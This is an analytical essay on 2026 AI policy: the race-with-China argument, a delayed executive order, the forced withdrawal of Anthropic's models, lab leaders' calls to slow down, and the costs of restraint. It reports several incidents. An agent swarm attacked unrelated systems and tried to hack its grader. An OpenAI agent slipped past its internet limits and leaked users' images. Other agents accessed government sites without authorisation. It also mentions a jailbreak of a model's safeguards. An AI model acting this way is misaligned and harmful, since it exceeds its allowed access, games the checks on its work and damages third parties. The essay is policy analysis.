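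Cruz's hearing showed how widely politicians shared the goal of beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that talk of an arms race has encouraged deregulation, quotes the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell as wanting to "win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But politicians who shared this goal still disagreed about the law. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

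Hegseth went further than the others by putting the argument into an order that his department had to follow. He used "imperfect alignment" to mean AI whose behaviour does not fully match human goals, one of the main problems that labs would study if they had more time. The order covered how fast the armed forces adopt AI and did not set a pace for the companies that train it. It could still affect those companies as suppliers, because a lab that delays a model to work on alignment now has a large potential customer that considers moving too slowly a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

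### The executive order of May 2026

In May 2026, reporters traced how the race argument, made in a phone call, led to a presidential decision within hours. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May.

Most of the draft concerned defending the government's own computers. The part about labs was voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model", under a threshold that the National Security Agency would set using classified tests. The developer could then give officials access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The draft said that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call* as about the mildest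 serious response the government could have made.

The White House called off the ceremony for Trump's AI executive order about three hours before it was due to start. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since Wednesday night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI chief, reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American labs and give China the lead. One official said that Sacks's call had "derailed" the order. That morning, Trump publicly gave America's lead over China as his reason for the delay.

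Reporters also heard explanations unrelated to China. One person told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. An industry source questioned why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding software flaws, and asked whether labs that shared a model with Washington for 90 days could still let allied governments test it.

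Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The maximum period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30, and agencies now also had to consult the commerce secretary. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises to enhance "our global AI dominance" but does not mention China. It keeps the sentence about licensing.

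No single explanation fits all of this. Hostility to regulation alone would not easily explain why Trump signed a nearly identical order less than two weeks later. The chief executives' absence might explain the new date, but not the shorter period of access. The cut to 30 days fits a concern about delay, whether Trump's own or one he had heard from the industry. If the argument about racing China was responsible, it gained the companies only 12 days and a shorter access period in a programme they could decline to join.

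Trump was also under pressure to increase oversight of AI. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted the order signed. Yet when Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation, Bessent used the race argument himself, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. So an official who talks about beating China may still want the government to examine American models before release.

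The episode suggested that there was little political room for even a voluntary scheme, since a few calls were apparently enough to hold up one that the White House was ready to announce. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that voluntary cooperation had become the upper limit of federal policy on frontier AI, when it could have been the minimum. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes another draft that also stalled, for a self-regulatory organisation that would cover the leading AI companies.

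Writing on 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein also predicted that if the government had no orderly process for dealing with dangerous models, it would improvise one under pressure when a threat appeared, and would probably overreach.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the underlying model, and Fable 5 was a version that Anthropic had released widely with safeguards against misuse.

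Researchers at Amazon had found a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that drew out information about security flaws in software. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about it first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed it with American officials. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the company's best product off the market.

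Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying, without success, to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model. A person at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it would not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5:20 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

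Lutnick's letter used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models without a licence, wherever they lived. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on the letter. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

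Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. Anthropic said that someone had essentially asked Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

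The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

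Accounts differ on how much China had to do with it. Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. But Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China.

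Both accounts could be true, because Lutnick may have put a reason in the letter that nobody had given on the phone. Export controls deal with foreign access, so he needed to describe a foreign danger even if the jailbreak was what had alarmed officials. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

The administration's relations with Anthropic may also have mattered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the company was already on a Pentagon blacklist. Jassy had reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general, yet the letter covered only Anthropic's. However, officials asked Anthropic to pause the release before sending the letter, which suggests they would have accepted a voluntary withdrawal.

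The promise in Trump's June order did little to protect labs. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the government can still require licences under other laws, as Lutnick did in his letter. The voluntary review could not have replaced that letter, because agencies had until 1 August to design the review. Government access before release might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says American officials had already helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

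### Two different worries about China

In May the worry was that Chinese developers would overtake American ones if American labs had to wait, and in June it was that foreign governments, including China's, might use an American model. An official could have both worries and want labs to build models as fast as possible while keeping those models from foreigners. The June withdrawal is therefore only weak evidence that the administration would accept slower development. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models but didn't limit training of the next one, although foreign employees' loss of access could have slowed Anthropic's research.

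Still, the withdrawal suggests that competition with China does not always stop the government from holding an American lab back. Officials made a leading developer withdraw its best products for almost three weeks while its American competitors kept selling theirs. That was a much heavier burden than the voluntary review Trump had postponed in May.

Different behaviour also drew political pressure in the two cases. In May, supporters of a cautious measure had to defend themselves against the charge of helping China, while in June Anthropic got into trouble for refusing when officials asked it to be cautious. A lab considering a slowdown in the summer of 2026 could not assume that Washington would punish it for slowing down or let it move fast.

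Personal access may have mattered as much as any argument about China. Trump spoke to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg in the hours before he postponed the order, and Jassy spoke to officials the day Lutnick sent his letter. Frazier and Rozenshtein had complained after the first episode that American AI policy depended on who had last talked to the president. If so, a lab could not tell from federal plans and orders how much caution the government would accept.

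## September 2026: calls to slow down and the leaders' response

In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. President Trump, members of his administration and the Speaker of the House responded. By the end of the month the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI, and Trump had signed the Accord with six companies.

### The July letter and a resignation

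Employees called for restraint before their employers did. At the end of July, more than 1,000 of them signed a letter in which they asked the US government to support work on tools that would make a slowdown possible. This was a smaller request than the one in the 2023 letter, which was for labs to slow down at once.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. In posts announcing the resignation, reprinted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press. The first post had 172 million views when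 Mok wrote about it on 17 September.

Coxon worked with these people and gave up a job before speaking out, so Coxon's account of what they say in private deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because those colleagues could be wrong.

The company heads spoke up within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that they agreed after Coxon's warning, but Amodei gave his own reasons, which went back months.

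### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was no longer enough without pacing. He expected progress to seem fast even with pacing.

One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought that this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

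His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a more skilled swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

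The timetable reflected a personal worry, and other experts could reasonably choose a different timetable. The incident is firmer evidence because it had already happened and METR had investigated it. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this incident had happened to it.

He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time to work on alignment. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

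### A plan in three steps

Amodei proposed that each lab host embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, the step that slowed it the least. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, since people working inside a lab can check whether it is keeping that promise.

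Coordination among democracies would include common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree to limit output can raise prices. Gan notes that the Justice Department's guidance is to judge qualifying joint work on standards case by case, weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. Gan sees a case for treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

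For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought the two countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

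Amodei argued that a country that went from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could become much safer. He compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might accept a cap, but a cap on AI would be harder to verify, because training runs are much harder to see than the missile silos that satellites could count.

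### Why China was the hardest part

Amodei accepted much of the race argument. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he wrote, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead.

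This limit was much tighter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, because the American lead was probably only two to eight months. Suppose that American labs gained an extra year by going at half speed for two years. If China continued at full speed, an eight-month American lead would become a four-month Chinese one. China would have to slow to 83% of full speed or less for the United States not to fall behind, or to 58% or less if the American lead were only two months.

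Amodei's plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, either by agreement or because export controls leave it short of chips. He wanted to try both, but Chinese commentators saw the combination as an attempt to contain China.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without demonstrating it. A country can be ahead in models and behind in robots, factories or energy, and a drone fleet needs all of these. Bauschard wants to know which capability would let China defeat American defences, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

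Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This objection seems weaker, because Amodei treats these as separate possibilities. China could lose control of its AI, or it could keep control and use the AI against democracies.

A more serious objection is that a large American lead could provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Beijing could see a widening gap as its last chance to act. Trying to gain time through export controls carries this risk, which an agreed slowdown would avoid.

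### Replies from the industry

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would bring them in too. Musk and other industry leaders also said that AI development needed to slow down. Although they agreed on this, Altman's firmest promise was to bring in evaluators, who check a lab's work but don't control how fast it develops AI.

Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. A company does not need to wait for either to act alone, including by slowing down. However, an agreement among the labs to slow down together is the step most likely to need legal protection, and in Gan's model it achieves far more than one lab's restraint.

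Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, objected to the calls for a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and could lose business if they trained fewer large models. But the loss might be smaller than expected, because a lab that shifted compute from research to serving paying customers would still need the chips.

Other critics doubted that Amodei should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. By his account, the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, talking of a $30 trillion market, and had barely managed two profitable quarters in a row. A company in that position might benefit from a slowdown that left the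 companies' ranking unchanged.

OpenAI's support counts somewhat against that suspicion, because a company that is behind has little reason to endorse a plan that would keep it behind. But as long as nobody had set a limit, endorsing the plan committed OpenAI to little.

ABC News listed competition, the pursuit of profit and pushback from Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested that people might come to judge AI companies the way they judge airlines, by their reliability and how long they have gone without a crash.

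### Replies from politicians

Trump responded to the company heads on 13 September, while he was in Ireland, by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this means that coming second is worth nothing, the belief that makes restraint hardest to justify in models of a race. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, similarly writes that, in Trump's view, beating China matters most.

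David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told companies that wanted to slow down to do so by themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium. Bessent said AI companies should be accountable, but that the United States had to stay ahead.

The four men's positions on slowing down differ. A politician can oppose a moratorium, which is a legal ban, and still think that a company is free to delay its own models, which is more or less what Sacks said. Bessent's two aims are compatible with audits, safety tests, and any delay short enough to keep the United States ahead. Only Trump's remark was directly about whether slowing down is wise, and it did not forbid a lab from doing so.

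Amodei most wanted Washington to help labs agree on a common limit, which the distinction between voluntary and binding restraint leaves out. Labs could agree to a limit voluntarily and still need the government's help because of antitrust law. A lab that took Sacks at his word would have permission to slow down but no assurance that its competitors would too.

### The Trump-Xi summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. It was their third meeting since Trump returned to office, after Busan in October 2025 and Beijing in May. The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange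 views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Bessent, who spoke of staying ahead, had also focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

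Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. An early call from Washington would give Beijing a reason to wait, if it believed the explanation.

Neither government has explained how the channel will work. The fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A lab might also hide an accident from its own government, which would then have nothing to report.

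The two governments described the agreement in different terms. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and does not mention a new name. The two accounts otherwise agree in substance. The ministry lists the agreement seventh of eight results.

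The two governments announced no agreement at any of Amodei's levels, not even the ban on obviously dangerous uses that he thought most feasible. They also announced no limits on training, no shared tests and no way to inspect each other's labs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the meeting left unresolved.

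The American side also set limits on what it would accept. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan notes that the United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. A limit on the pace of AI development agreed only with China would not necessarily amount to global governance, but Kratsios's statements make it seem less likely that the administration would propose the kind of global standards body Amodei had suggested.

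Still, Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought the small steps worthwhile, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw such working-level contact as an effort to make the relationship more durable. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, about nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. That history gives some reason for patience, but nine years would be far too long if Amodei's timetable of six to 12 months is anywhere near right.

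### The Accord of 29 September

Three days after the two governments published their accounts of the summit, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text is one page long. It asks each company to put four layers of controls and audits in place, which Gan describes as follows:

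- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company provides a further check.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also said they would meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Gan notes that such meetings may raise their own antitrust concerns.

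The Accord sets no penalties and does not require a company to publish what its auditors find. It has no provision on how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time.

According to Basu, Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu says Sacks treated the matter as settled.

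Sitting beside Trump at the White House, Huang said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. He had objected to a slowdown earlier in the month, but his company and Amodei's both signed the Accord. Both could sign because the Accord did not settle whether to slow AI development, the question on which the two men disagreed.

The same day, by Basu's account, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside checks might matter because executives can ignore internal warnings. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would make that harder, at least if both learned of the warnings and were willing to press executives on them.

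### What the Accord could change

In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from finishing early. Putting the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still decide how fast to go.

The Accord could still reduce danger if it led labs to do more or better safety research. The table gives Gan's results for both possibilities. The takeoff lengths in the last two rows come from putting his research shares into his arrival formula.

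| Effect of the Accord | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| Labs raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute | 75% | about 16 months | 54% | 4% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | about 17 months | 66% | 5% |

In both cases the labs race faster than before. When safety research is more productive, a month of delay prevents less danger, so the labs have less reason to wait. If they had kept their old speed, the more productive research would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to 63%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of that reduction.

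Gan's model does not measure how well auditors and boards do their work, and it assumes that competition between the labs stays the same. When Gan halves how much finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls to 49%. Auditors could have a similar effect if they held back the least careful labs for longest, because the first lab to finish would not necessarily be the first to sell. The Accord gives little reason to expect this, since it has no penalty for a lab that ignores its auditor.

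The case for the Accord is that it is better than waiting for a treaty limiting AI, which could take years. The summit had just produced a dialogue and a channel with no agreed definition of an incident. Gan's own figures give this argument some support, since raising safety research to 25% of compute would produce about three tenths of the improvement that a common rule would. But the Accord includes no request for such an increase.

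Outside auditors may be more useful later. A government that wanted to limit the speed of AI development would need people who understood the labs and could tell whether they were complying. The Accord could help create that profession before anyone agrees on a limit.

The danger is that politicians will treat the Accord as a substitute for a limit. Amodei and Sacks both endorsed it but expected different things to follow. If Congress reads it as Sacks did, lawmakers may feel less need to act, which could delay binding rules. The Accord's clause about future laws leaves room for such rules but doesn't require anyone to pursue them.

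### Which cautious steps survived

By the end of the month, Amodei's proposals had fared very differently.

| Proposal on 12 September | Position on 30 September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every lab | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators, and all six signatories had accepted an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Common safety standards | The signatories had agreed to meet regularly to set them |
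| Limits on the rate of progress within democracies | Absent from the Accord |
| A ban on obviously dangerous uses, agreed with China | Not announced |
| Testing before release, agreed with China | Not announced |
| A speed limit on self-improvement, agreed with China | Not announced |

Limits on how fast companies may develop AI did not survive, but checks on how carefully they work did, as did individual delays. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, 15 days after Trump's remark and one day before the company signed the Accord.

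Trump's remarks may have helped to take speed limits off the agenda, but the order of events doesn't establish that. On 12 September, the day before Trump spoke, Amodei had already called some of these steps much harder than others. Antitrust law, commercial rivalry and the difficulty of checking on China would have been obstacles to a speed limit even if Trump had said nothing.

Fear of losing the race is a weaker explanation for the lack of a ban on dangerous uses, because neither country would have to slow its general progress much to promise not to use AI for biological weapons. Perhaps two weeks was too short to negotiate such a promise. Or the administration may have disliked international rules on AI whether or not they affected the race, as Kratsios's hostility to global governance suggests.

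Support for outside checks had grown since May, when Trump postponed the order on voluntary government reviews. In September he presided over an agreement on audits, but it relies on private auditors and company boards instead of government officials. Trump and his advisers may have objected more to the government's role than to caution. The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation had also made it harder for Washington to do nothing.

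Amodei continued to support speed limits. In November he welcomed the Accord and the incident channel, then proposed American legislation that would include limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

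## What restraint costs a developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the second half of 2026. Both also acknowledged, as Lotz notes, that slowing down for safety hurt their competitive position, but neither said by how much. Outsiders can only estimate the effect by looking at what each company gave up and how close its rivals were.

### Customers, staff and investors

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The pause followed a series of accidents. In one, an agent working on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Other incidents involved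 unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI dates the pause to September, a month after Heath reported a pause in training, so there may have been two pauses or one long one.

Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the release pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. The release pause probably hurts revenue sooner than the training delay, which mostly affects later sales. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

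Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what a six-week delay would cost a lab. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so finishing six weeks late multiplies them by about 0.9. If three labs were otherwise level, the late one's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33.3% to 31%, an expected loss of about $23 billion for every $1 trillion the prize is worth. Stopping almost all capability research would cost far more. A lab that did so alone would finish about four years after its rivals in Gan's model and have only about a 1% chance at the prize. The dollar figure is very uncertain because Gan assumed how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The large difference between a short delay and a near-total stop is more reliable.

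Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors did not seem to mind the delay, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) put the shares up about 8% at $98.85, which implies a previous price of about $91.50. They had been below $83 at one point the week before, so they were already recovering. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which could have affected the price.

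Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those teams will presumably make slower progress. In return, Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

A lab can also lose people by going too fast. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. Caution may therefore drive away researchers who want to build the strongest models but help keep those who fear such models.

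In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei thinks a lab that falls behind also loses influence, because a leading company can more easily draw competitors towards safer practices. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that a lab can still influence competitors to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses the footnote against him, since a lab that can raise standards from second place has less reason to race for first.

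### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' safety policies let them do less if competitors are careless or close behind. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

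OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only if it confirmed that the danger had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and judged that the adjustment would not add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer, to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety".

In early 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which covers the precautions it takes as its models become more powerful. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company promised to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Axios says this narrows the conditions under which Anthropic would hold back a model that could pose a catastrophic risk.

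Armstrong's model provides a serious argument for a condition like this. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a careful lab that loses the race to a careless one has protected nobody. But under the condition, the promise doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when labs are most tempted to neglect safety. If a few months is not a "significant lead", Anthropic's promise would rarely apply. Even if every lab adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them at a time, because two labs can't both be well ahead of the field.

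If every lab had a clause like OpenAI's, a single reckless release could allow all of them to relax their safeguards. They would still have to stay safer than the reckless developer, but they could fall well below their original standards.

Anthropic set a better condition for extending its November delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition depends on Anthropic's own work, so a rival's progress would not automatically end the delay. But Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied, so competition could still influence its decision.

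### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

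Anthropic's refusal lost it a government customer and official favour, and the military quickly found another supplier in OpenAI. Anthropic was still on a Pentagon blacklist months later, in June, when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. The refusal may have kept Claude out of uses that Anthropic considered wrong, but OpenAI's deal limited what else the refusal could achieve.

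Anthropic also gained users, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute. This shows that restraint can benefit a developer, at least with consumers, although chart rank doesn't measure revenue or how long the new users stayed. Some people may have downloaded the app because they admired the refusal, and others because Anthropic was in the news. A company that sells mainly to the military could not have offset its losses this way.

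The dispute was about what a customer could do with a finished model, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a lab that trained its next model more slowly. When OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down later in the year, the costs they acknowledged were competitive. Sacks had told companies that wanted to slow down to do so by themselves.

### What developers would concede to China

Amodei's public position allows American labs to give up some of their lead over China, but not all of it. According to Parekh, he wrote in November that American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If every American lab had waited six weeks, the delay would have used up 12% to 23% of that lead. Only Anthropic announced the six-week delay, so the country probably lost much less.

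His conduct fits his position, because by delaying, Anthropic mainly gave up time to its American competitors. The delay might even help the United States keep its lead, because it was partly meant to make the model's weights, or trained parameters, harder to steal. A foreign lab that stole them could catch up with Anthropic almost at once.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei makes three points in reply to the race argument: the United States has other ways to restrain China, it must weigh competition against safety, and it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). His position has therefore changed little since September.

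OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this means they would let China build it first if OpenAI could not do so safely. But the same essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A pause in training is only a mild test of the promise, since OpenAI could expect to resume. The test would be much harder if OpenAI believed that its methods for controlling superintelligence were inadequate and that a Chinese lab was about to build it.

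Chinese developers have also given up some capability for safety. On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

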